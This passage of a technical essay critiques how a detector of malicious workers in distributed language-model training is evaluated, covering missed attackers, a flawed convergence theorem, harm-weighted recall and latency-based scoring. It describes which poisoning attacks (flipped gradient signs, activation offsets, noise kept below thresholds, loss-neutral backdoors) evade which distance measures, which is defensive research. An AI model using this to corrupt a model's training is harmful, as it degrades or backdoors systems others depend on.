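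Evaluators are most likely to leave out the defended run without an attack, but some defences reduce a model's quality even when there is no attack. Krum, for example, keeps only one worker's gradient, so a stage with eight workers that each process 12 sequences would train on 12 sequences per step instead of 96. When Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan against mixed attacks on FineWeb, the final losses were 3.873 and 3.883, compared with 3.827 for SENTINEL with plain averaging.

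The differences of 0.046 and 0.056 are larger than random variation would normally explain, which casts some doubt on the researchers' view that neither rule significantly affected convergence. Recall was also lower with either rule (80.6%) than without them (92.3%), so missed attackers may have contributed. A run with SENTINEL and Krum but no attackers would show how much of the difference comes from Krum.

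The published results for SENTINEL include all four runs for the basic attacks and for the attackers that knew how SENTINEL works, which share the same clean runs, but not for the other experiments listed here:

| Experiment | Clean, no defence | Clean, SENTINEL | Attack, no defence | Attack, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attacks, 128 workers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attackers that knew how SENTINEL works, 128 workers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
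| Mixed attacks, 128 workers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1.2-billion-parameter model | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4-billion-parameter and mixture-of-experts models | yes | no | no | yes |
| 30,000-step runs | yes | no | no | yes |
| 256 workers | no | no | no | yes |

The missing run is a minor problem for the mixed attacks. The basic tests already showed that many of the individual attacks are destructive, so a mixture of them would probably have damaged an undefended model badly.

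Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the losses in their large-scale tests as comparable to those of unattacked baselines, but they list no such baseline for the test with 256 workers. Losses in that test range from 3.890 to 3.981. The clean run with 128 workers ended at 3.821 on the same dataset, although it processed only half as much text per step. The higher losses could come from the attacks, from SENTINEL or from training settings that suited the larger batch less well. A clean run with 256 workers would be the first step towards finding out.

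## Test the claim that missed attackers do no harm

SENTINEL's recall is low in some tests, but Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this matters little because it misses only weak attacks, which barely change a worker's results and so should barely affect the model. An organiser who accepts this argument can tolerate a recall of 67%, or even zero.

The argument rests on a scatter plot of F1 against final loss, a convergence theorem, and a run on rented machines that kept training although SENTINEL missed a third of the attackers. The harm from missed attackers is described as "limited" or "negligible" in some places and as nonexistent in others. The evidence supports the claim of limited or negligible harm better than the claim of no harm.

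### The runs behind the scatter plot

Dolatabadi and colleagues say the plot covers more than 75 attack setups, although the three tables behind it list 72 attacks and 3 clean runs. No run with SENTINEL on ended with a loss above 3.99, while losses without it reached 11.76. So missed attackers didn't ruin the model in any of these tests.

The plot is less suited to showing whether they made the model slightly worse. F1 also falls when a detector bans honest workers, which hardly changes the loss. The clean losses also differ between datasets, so 3.82 is normal on C4 but high on OpenWebText. It is clearer to sort the runs by recall and subtract the loss of SENTINEL's clean run on the same dataset:

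| Attack runs | Number of runs | Recall | Rise in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs without missed attackers | 48 | 100% | at most 0.022 |
| Offset added to activations | 3 | 79–92% | 0.009 to 0.011 |
| "Invisible" noise added to gradients | 9 | 75–92% | 0.055 to 0.149 |
| Gradient signs flipped | 12 | 0–17% | 0.070 to 0.217 |

In 21 of the 24 runs with missed attackers, the loss rose more than in any of the 48 runs without them.

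On C4, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers that flipped a random 1% of their gradient signs. The loss ended at 3.990, about 0.17 higher than in the clean runs, so perplexity was about 18% higher. The gap in loss is about twenty times the largest standard deviation in the repeated runs (0.008), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The longer runs give a rough idea of how much training a loss difference of 0.17 represents. Without attackers, the same model ended at a loss of 3.821 after 5,000 steps on C4 and 3.347 after 30,000. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, a clean run would reach 3.990 after about 2,600 steps. The missed attackers would then have wasted almost half of the training. This is only an estimate, because the learning rate follows a different schedule in a shorter run.

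The same gap is small compared with the damage that SENTINEL prevented. Replacing activations with zeros raised an undefended model's loss by 7.94, about 47 times as much. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid a wrecked run could reasonably accept a detector that stops this attack but misses flipped signs, though the missed attack would still do some harm.

Tests with other setups gave mixed results. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers that added an offset to their activations or gradients. The final loss was only 0.015 above the clean run's when they altered activations, which supports the claim, but 0.082 above it when they altered gradients.

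Another test used a compression scheme that shrinks the signals between stages by 96%. SENTINEL had zero recall against only one attack, which added a random offset to activations. That run had the highest final loss of the 13 in the test (4.325, against 4.247 to 4.300 for the others). Without a clean run for comparison, the size of the harm is unclear.

### The run on rented machines

In the SWARM test with both activation and gradient attacks, SENTINEL's recall was 66.7%, so it never banned 12 or 13 of the attackers, depending on whether 36 or 39 took part. Training continued with SENTINEL but broke down without it.

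The missed attacks may have been too weak to disrupt training, as Dolatabadi and colleagues believe, but the published results include no table of final losses for this test. A rise of 0.17 would be hard to see on a graph that also has to fit a failed run. The mixture of attacks included flipped gradient signs, which SENTINEL had missed in the basic tests while the loss rose.

In a second SWARM run, which used only gradient attacks, SENTINEL's recall was 75%. One of the five attack types was scaling, which in the basic tests meant reversing all the signs. If the attackers were split evenly among the types, about 20% of them used scaling. That is close to the 25% that SENTINEL missed, so most of the missed attackers may have been using scaling. Listing the missed attackers by type would test this.

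### What the theorem proves

The theorem links the detection threshold to the progress of training in three steps:

1. An attacker can change its activations by up to τ / (L·(1 + γ)) without drawing a flag, where τ is the threshold, γ the share of attackers at the stage and L the sensitivity of the distance measure.
2. A change of that size can alter the stage's averaged parameter gradient by at most ζ = γ·G·τ / (L·(1 + γ)), where G measures how much the model can amplify it.
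3. If every gradient error is at most ζ, then over *T* steps

average squared gradient length ≤ (initial loss − lowest possible loss) / (αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²) / α.

The constants α, C₂ and D depend mainly on the learning rate and the momentum setting, and σ² is the random variation in the gradients. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the attackers' term, C₂ζ²/α, does not. The attackers' term is proportional to τ², so halving the threshold cuts it to a quarter.

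The theorem's formula limits the steepness of the loss, although Dolatabadi and colleagues informally describe the result as a limit on how far the final solution can be from the best one. Training can reach a flat region where the loss is still high, so the theorem doesn't limit the final loss.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious.
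- The threshold is fixed, whereas SENTINEL's changes during the run.
- The distance measure and every stage of the model have Lipschitz bounds. A function has a Lipschitz bound *K* if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than *K* times that amount.
- The optimiser is gradient descent with momentum. The experiments used AdamW.
- The changes are small enough for a linear approximation.

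The first step also has a logical gap. A Lipschitz bound guarantees that a small change produces a small distance and so escapes detection. The theorem requires the converse, that every change which escapes detection is small, but a Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee this.

A reversed gradient can lie about as far from the moving average as the honest one. Suppose the average is close to zero and an honest gradient has length 5. The reversed gradient also has length 5, although the attacker has changed it by 10. This may be why SENTINEL catches reversed activations but misses reversed gradients. Plain Euclidean distance does allow a limit on the attacker's change. If the honest and false results both lie within a distance *r* of the average, they are at most 2*r* apart. But *r* then has to cover the whole normal spread of honest results, so the limit is much looser.

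The size of a change to a gradient is a poor predictor of its harm. Flipping 1% of the signs changes a gradient by roughly a fifth of its length, while reversing all of them changes it by twice its length. But without a defence, the 1% attack raised the loss on C4 by 0.16 and the full reversal raised it by 0.07. The 1% attack also raised the loss more on FineWeb and OpenWebText.

### How errors grow through the later stages

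The factor G contains the product of the Lipschitz bounds of all the later stages, and the attackers' term contains G². If each of ten later stages could double a change, that term would be about a million times as large as if none of them amplified it.

Even this may be too low, because the proof includes the product only once. A false activation distorts both the forward and the backward pass, so a more careful bound would include the product twice.

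It is also unclear whether the stages have such bounds. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product self-attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that bounds exist for inputs within a limited range but grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. The theorem could use these local bounds if the activations stayed within a known range.

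The resulting numbers can be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 145 million parameters while limiting their Lipschitz bounds. With a whole-model bound below 10, accuracy on web text was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a factor that large, the theorem would allow almost any amount of damage.

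Real amplification is probably far lower. Newhouse and colleagues found that the largest activation in the model with the huge bound was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so the model was far from its worst case. But loose estimates don't explain all the growth with depth. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that in small trained networks, both the upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose with the number of layers. The published slopes imply that doubling the depth multiplies the upper estimate by about 10 and the lower one by about 4.

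Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds aren't the tightest possible and say they wanted to establish a mathematical connection between detection and training. Their theorem does that under its assumptions, but an organiser can't use it to predict whether loss will rise by 0.01 or 1. To find out, an evaluator could set the threshold at several values, have attackers stay just below it each time, and measure the final loss. The published experiments don't include such a test.

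Earlier work on data parallelism gives some reason to expect harm from attackers of this kind. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that a few workers could interfere with training and defeat all the defences of the time by making small, coordinated changes within the normal range. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) repeated the attack with 24 malicious workers out of 50, who could shift their gradients by about 1.5 standard deviations and still look normal. The attack did harm even though it stayed within the normal range, but the new defence in that paper restored full accuracy.

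### Which attackers the detector misses

SENTINEL's test of single distance measures shows most clearly that the number of missed attackers is a poor guide to the harm they do. The table is sorted by the number missed, which is inferred from the percentages.

| Distance measure | Attackers missed | Honest workers banned | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 2 of 36 | 51 | 56.2% | 6.332 |
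| All four measures | 3 of 39 | 7 | 87.8% | 3.831 |
| Absolute deviation | 4 of 36 | 13 | 79.0% | 3.883 |
| Sign-flip ratio | 6 of 36 | 40 | 56.6% | 8.882 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 9 of 36 | 9 | 75.0% | 10.274 |

Absolute deviation and Euclidean distance again had similar F1 scores but very different losses. The Wasserstein version missed fewer attackers than absolute deviation but ended with a far higher loss, though its false bans may have contributed to that loss.

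Every row used the same mixture of attacks, so destructive attacks evidently can escape a detector that uses the wrong measure. The claim that only weak attacks escape therefore has to be tested for each detector and each kind of attack.

### Weight each attacker by its harm

Plain recall counts every attacker equally. An evaluator can instead give each attacker a weight *w*, the amount by which its attack raises the final loss when there is no defence:

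harm-weighted recall = sum of *w* over banned attackers / sum of *w* over all attackers.

This example uses three attacks on C4, with 24 attackers each. Each attack's weight is its undefended loss (7.675, 4.218 or 3.982) minus the clean loss of 3.821. Detector A has SENTINEL's published recall for each attack, and detector B is invented.

| Attack | Weight | Banned by A | Banned by B |
|---|---|---|---|
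| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 3.854 | 24 | 12 |
| "Invisible" noise in gradients, 90% setting | 0.397 | 18 | 24 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0.161 | 0 | 24 |
| **Plain recall** | | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| **Harm-weighted recall** | | 94.1% | 56.3% |

For A, the calculation is (24 × 3.854 + 18 × 0.397) / (24 × 4.412) = 94.1%. B leaves half of the most destructive attackers in the run, even though its plain recall is much higher than A's.

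A detector can score high even when the attackers it misses do real damage. If the harms are additive, the attackers that A missed would raise the loss by 0.161 plus a quarter of 0.397, or about 0.26, and perplexity would be 30% higher. An evaluator should therefore report the missed harm in units of loss as well as the percentage.

The remaining harm is probably not proportional to the share of attackers missed. In the C4 test with gradient noise at the 90% setting, SENTINEL missed 25% of the attackers, but about 37% of the rise in loss seen without a defense remained. In all nine tests with gradient noise, the share of harm that remained was between 1.2 and 2 times the share of attackers missed. One possible reason is that the banned attackers had been active for 53 to 230 iterations on average before they were banned. Another is that the first few attackers do most of the damage.

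If the second reason is right, the formula gives too much credit for catching most of a destructive group. A detector that bans 23 of the 24 attackers sending old activations gets 96% of the credit for that attack, but the remaining attacker might still do serious damage. Measuring each weight in a run with a single attacker would help. The evaluator should repeat this with the attacker at several stages, since the harm can depend on its position.

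The weights also omit any harm that validation loss doesn't measure. An attacker that plants a backdoor without raising the loss has a weight of zero, so a detector could miss it and still have a harm-weighted recall of 100%.

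## Report the measures together, or combine them in one score

An organiser who has to rank twenty detectors, or run software that searches for the best threshold, needs a single score. To combine precision, recall and latency in that score, the organiser must decide how many iterations of delay are as bad as one false ban or one missed attacker. Two detectors can then get the same score even though one is slow and the other bans honest workers.

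Organisers often don't need a combined score. If one detector is at least as good as another on every measure, they can choose it without weighting the measures. They can also set limits first, for example by rejecting every detector that bans more than 1% of honest workers, and then choose the fastest of the rest.

### Latency-weighted F1

Much of the work on combined scores comes from research on mental health, where software reads a person's social media posts in order and raises an alert if it finds signs of depression. Delay is the number of posts it reads before the alert. *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* (2018), by Sadeque, Xu and Bethard, proposed multiplying F1 by a factor for speed. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021*, the report on a yearly competition in early detection, give the formula. A correct alert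 after *k* posts receives

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p·(k − 1))),

which is 0 for an alert after the first post and approaches 1 as the delay grows. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty, and the final score is F1 × speed.

The constant *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. Sadeque and colleagues chose it so that the penalty reaches one half at the median number of posts per user. An evaluator who wants the penalty to reach one half at *h* iterations sets *p* to ln 3 / (*h* − 1).

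Two of SENTINEL's tests on C4 had the same F1 of 94.1% but average latencies of 13.21 and 70.91 iterations. Latency-weighted F1 separates them, but the constant determines by how much:

| Penalty reaches one half at | Score at latency 13.21 | Score at latency 70.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 iterations | 81.3 | 32.5 |
| 142 iterations (the competition's constant, *p* = 0.0078) | 89.6 | 69.1 |
| 500 iterations | 92.8 | 86.9 |

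Moving the half-point from 50 to 500 shrinks the gap from 49 points to 6. A training run has no natural equivalent of the median number of posts, so the evaluator has to justify the constant some other way, such as by basing it on how long a strong attack takes to ruin an undefended model.

The scores in the table also use mean latencies, because those are the published figures, whereas the formula uses the median. The difference could be large. In SENTINEL's 30,000-step runs, the median was 5 in every case, while the means ranged from 44 to 320. If the slower test's median were also 5, its score with a half-point of 50 would be 89.9 instead of 32.5, and could be higher than the other test's.

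Multiplying F1 by speed can also score a detector that bans everyone above a slower but much more accurate one. Suppose all 24 attackers started together and a detector banned all 104 workers under test in that iteration. Its F1 would be 37.5% and its speed 1, for a score of 37.5. With the half-point at 50, that would be higher than the score of a detector that caught every attacker with three false bans but took 71 iterations.

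Researchers also disagree about whether missed cases should count towards latency. According to Parapar and colleagues, the original paper calculated latency over everyone at risk, while the competition uses only the people the software correctly flagged. They argue that a missed person never generates an alert and so has no latency. The competition's version avoids penalising a miss twice, since recall already counts it. But its speed factor can improve when a detector misses attackers that are hard to detect, so the score should still be reported with recall.

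### The early risk detection error

Sadeque and colleagues designed their score to replace an older one, the early risk detection error (ERDE). Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, defined it as an average cost per person, so lower is better:

- A false alert costs c_fp.
- A missed case costs c_fn.
- A correct alert after *k* posts costs c_tp × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))).
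- A correct decision not to raise an alert costs nothing.

They suggest setting c_fn to 1 and c_fp to the share of positive cases, so that a detector can't score well just by never raising an alert. Where late detection has severe consequences, they set c_tp equal to c_fn, which makes a very late alert score as badly as no alert.

The constant *o* acts almost as a deadline. The cost of a correct alert rises from 12% to 88% of its maximum between two posts before *o* and two posts after it. Applied to SENTINEL's two tests, and assuming that every attacker lasted exactly the average time, this has an odd effect:

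| | *o* = 50 | *o* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latency 13.21, 3 false bans | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Latency 70.91, 3 false bans | 23.7% | 0.7% |
| No bans at all | 23.1% | 23.1% |

With a deadline of 50, the slower detector scores worse than one that never bans any workers, but with a deadline of 100 it scores as well as the faster one.

Something similar happened in the 2021 competition, where one task was to find signs of compulsive gambling among 2,348 users, 164 of whom were gamblers. The best system had a precision of 58.6% and a recall of 93.9%, with a median delay of 11 posts. With *o* at 5, its error was 0.073. Four other entries flagged almost every user after the first post. Their precision was about 7%, yet their errors were lower, at 0.066 or 0.067. Raising no alerts would have given an error of about 0.070, so by this measure the best system was worse than doing nothing. Latency-weighted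 F1 ranked the entries more sensibly, with 0.693 for the best system and about 0.13 for the four that flagged almost everyone.

In *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) found a further problem in an earlier competition. The organisers released each person's posts in ten portions, and for active users even the first portion went past the deadline. With *o* set to 5, a system that classified everyone correctly after the first portion would have had an error of 10.60%, while one that flagged only the 18 depressed users with the fewest posts and missed the other 34 would have had an error of 10.61%.

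Trotzek and colleagues proposed measuring delay as a percentage of each person's posts instead. Parapar and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how many posts a person will write. The same problem arises with volunteers in a public training run, who can leave at any time. Trotzek and colleagues also criticise latency-weighted F1 for using absolute counts, but that is less of a problem when every worker submits one result per iteration.

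Despite these criticisms, ERDE is still used. *Early Depression Detection in Social Media* reports it with *o* at 5 and at 50, alongside F1. Using two deadlines at least lets a reader see whether the ranking depends on the deadline.

### Numenta's time window

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark tests software that looks for anomalies in streams of data. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) describes its scoring. Each anomaly has a time window, and a detection earns more the earlier it comes within the window. With a reward of 1 for a detection and a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, the score of a detection is

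2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1,

where *y* is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. An immediate detection therefore earns 0.99 and one at the very end earns 0. After the window the score turns negative, gradually at first, because the benchmark treats a slightly late detection more leniently than a false alarm far from any anomaly. A window without a detection counts as a miss. The benchmark adds up the scores over all data files and offers three sets of weights, one standard and two that punish false alarms or misses more heavily. Its developers call the latter two "somewhat arbitrary" and let users change the weights.

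*Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) notes that true negatives don't count toward the score. A detector therefore gets no direct credit for leaving honest workers alone, although it loses points for each false ban.

*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) reports criticism by Singh and Olinsky that the scoring function isn't clearly defined for every situation, and that good results on the benchmark aren't enough for practical use. Malicious workers' attacks also don't end after a fixed time, so the evaluator has to invent the window. A ban after 70.91 iterations scores 0.62 if the window covers the first 100 iterations of an attack, but −0.78 if it covers only the first 50. A ban after 13.21 iterations scores between 0.95 and 0.97 with either window.

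### Expected cost

The constants in these scores have no obvious meaning for someone who runs a training job. An alternative is to add up what the attackers and the defence cost, in one unit. A convenient unit is the worker-step, the work of one machine for one iteration:

cost = *c* × corrupted results accepted + honest worker-steps lost to false bans + worker-steps spent on checking.

*c* is the number of worker-steps needed to repair the damage from one corrupted result. The organiser still has to estimate *c*, but can base the estimate on experiments.

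Dolatabadi and colleagues compare SENTINEL with full duplication of work on OpenWebText under mixed attacks. SENTINEL has an F1 of 89.5% at 12,966 tokens per second, and duplication has an assumed F1 of 100% at half that speed. Assuming perfect precision is optimistic, because when two machines disagree, the organiser needs a third computation to find out which result is wrong.

Taking the figures at face value, the costs for a 5,000-step run with 128 workers are roughly these:

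- **Duplication:** the same training takes twice as long, which adds 128 × 5,000 = 640,000 worker-steps. No corrupted results get through.
- **SENTINEL, checking:** 32 verifiers, the number in the test on rented machines, cost about as much as four workers at the prices Dolatabadi and colleagues quote. That adds 20,000 worker-steps.
- **SENTINEL, false bans:** three honest workers lose at most 4,000 iterations each, or 12,000 worker-steps.
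- **SENTINEL, corrupted results:** the 34 banned attackers lasted 52.7 iterations on average, and the five missed ones could attack for up to 4,000 each. That makes at most 21,800 corrupted results, some of which the verifiers would have blocked.

| Price *c* of one corrupted result | SENTINEL | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker-step | 54,000 | 640,000 |
| 10 worker-steps | 250,000 | 640,000 |
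| 28 worker-steps | 642,000 | 640,000 |
| 100 worker-steps | 2,212,000 | 640,000 |

SENTINEL wastes fewer worker-steps overall as long as each corrupted result does less than about 28 worker-steps of damage. In this test the damage was probably far smaller. The final loss was 3.784, versus 3.778 in a clean run. If the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the earlier estimate for C4, making up the difference would take about 110 more steps, or 14,000 worker-steps, which is less than one worker-step per corrupted result.

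Duplication takes as much computing as a second run. Judged by computing alone, it is worthwhile only if about 95% of runs would be lost completely with SENTINEL instead. The calculation changes if a damaged model could do serious harm after release, for example through a backdoor, or if volunteers supply the machines for free, since the organiser then mainly loses time.

Using a single value of *c* for all corrupted results is too crude for some comparisons. Suppose the organiser repeats 2% of the work at random on trusted machines, which uses 12,800 worker-steps and catches each attacker after 50 iterations on average. The 39 attackers would get about 1,950 corrupted results through, so random checks would score better than SENTINEL at every value of *c*. But the most destructive attacks would also last 50 iterations on average, whereas SENTINEL usually stops them within about six. The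 organiser should therefore set a separate value of *c* for each type of attack, in proportion to the weights used for harm-weighted recall.

### A model results table

Reporting the measures separately lets readers decide how much weight to give each one. The table below gives example results for an invented detector. The evaluator ran it on 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, with five random seeds, and repeated the five runs without attackers. Every attacker had at least 2,000 iterations before the run ended. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and each loss is an average over five runs.

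| Measure | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts under attack | 44 attackers banned, 6 missed; 9 honest workers banned, 441 kept | Percentages with an unknown number of workers behind them |
| Precision | 83.0% (70–92%) | A detector whose bans mostly hit honest workers |
| Recall | 88.0% (76–95%) | A detector that is precise because it rarely bans anyone |
| False-positive rate under attack | 2.0% (0.9–3.8%) | High recall from indiscriminate bans |
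| False-positive rate without attackers | 0.2% (0.0–1.1%) | Frequent bans when nothing is wrong |
| Median latency, missed attackers included | 8 iterations | A typical attacker that stays for hundreds of iterations |
| Recall within 10 and within 100 iterations | 60% and 80% | A good median that hides many slow bans |
| Loss, no attack, no defence | 3.820 | A poor model mistaken for the effect of an attack |
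| Loss, no attack, with detector | 3.822 | A defence that noticeably harms training by itself |
| Loss, attack, no defence | 5.100 | An attack too weak to test anything |
| Loss, attack, with detector | 3.860 | Serious lasting damage to average predictions |
| Throughput with and without detector | 12,600 and 13,000 tokens per second | Good detection bought with a large loss of speed |

This detector prevents 97% of the rise in loss, but loss is still 0.038 higher in the attacked run than in the clean run, which raises perplexity by about 4%. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.006, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The six missed attackers and the slow bans may both have contributed to it. The false-positive rate is ten times higher under attack than without attackers, which suggests that attacks lead the detector to flag more honest workers.

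If attackers made up 1% of workers and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 31%. The intervals are too narrow because workers aren't independent, so the results for each seed belong in an appendix. A paper that tests several attacks should also give each attack type its own rows.
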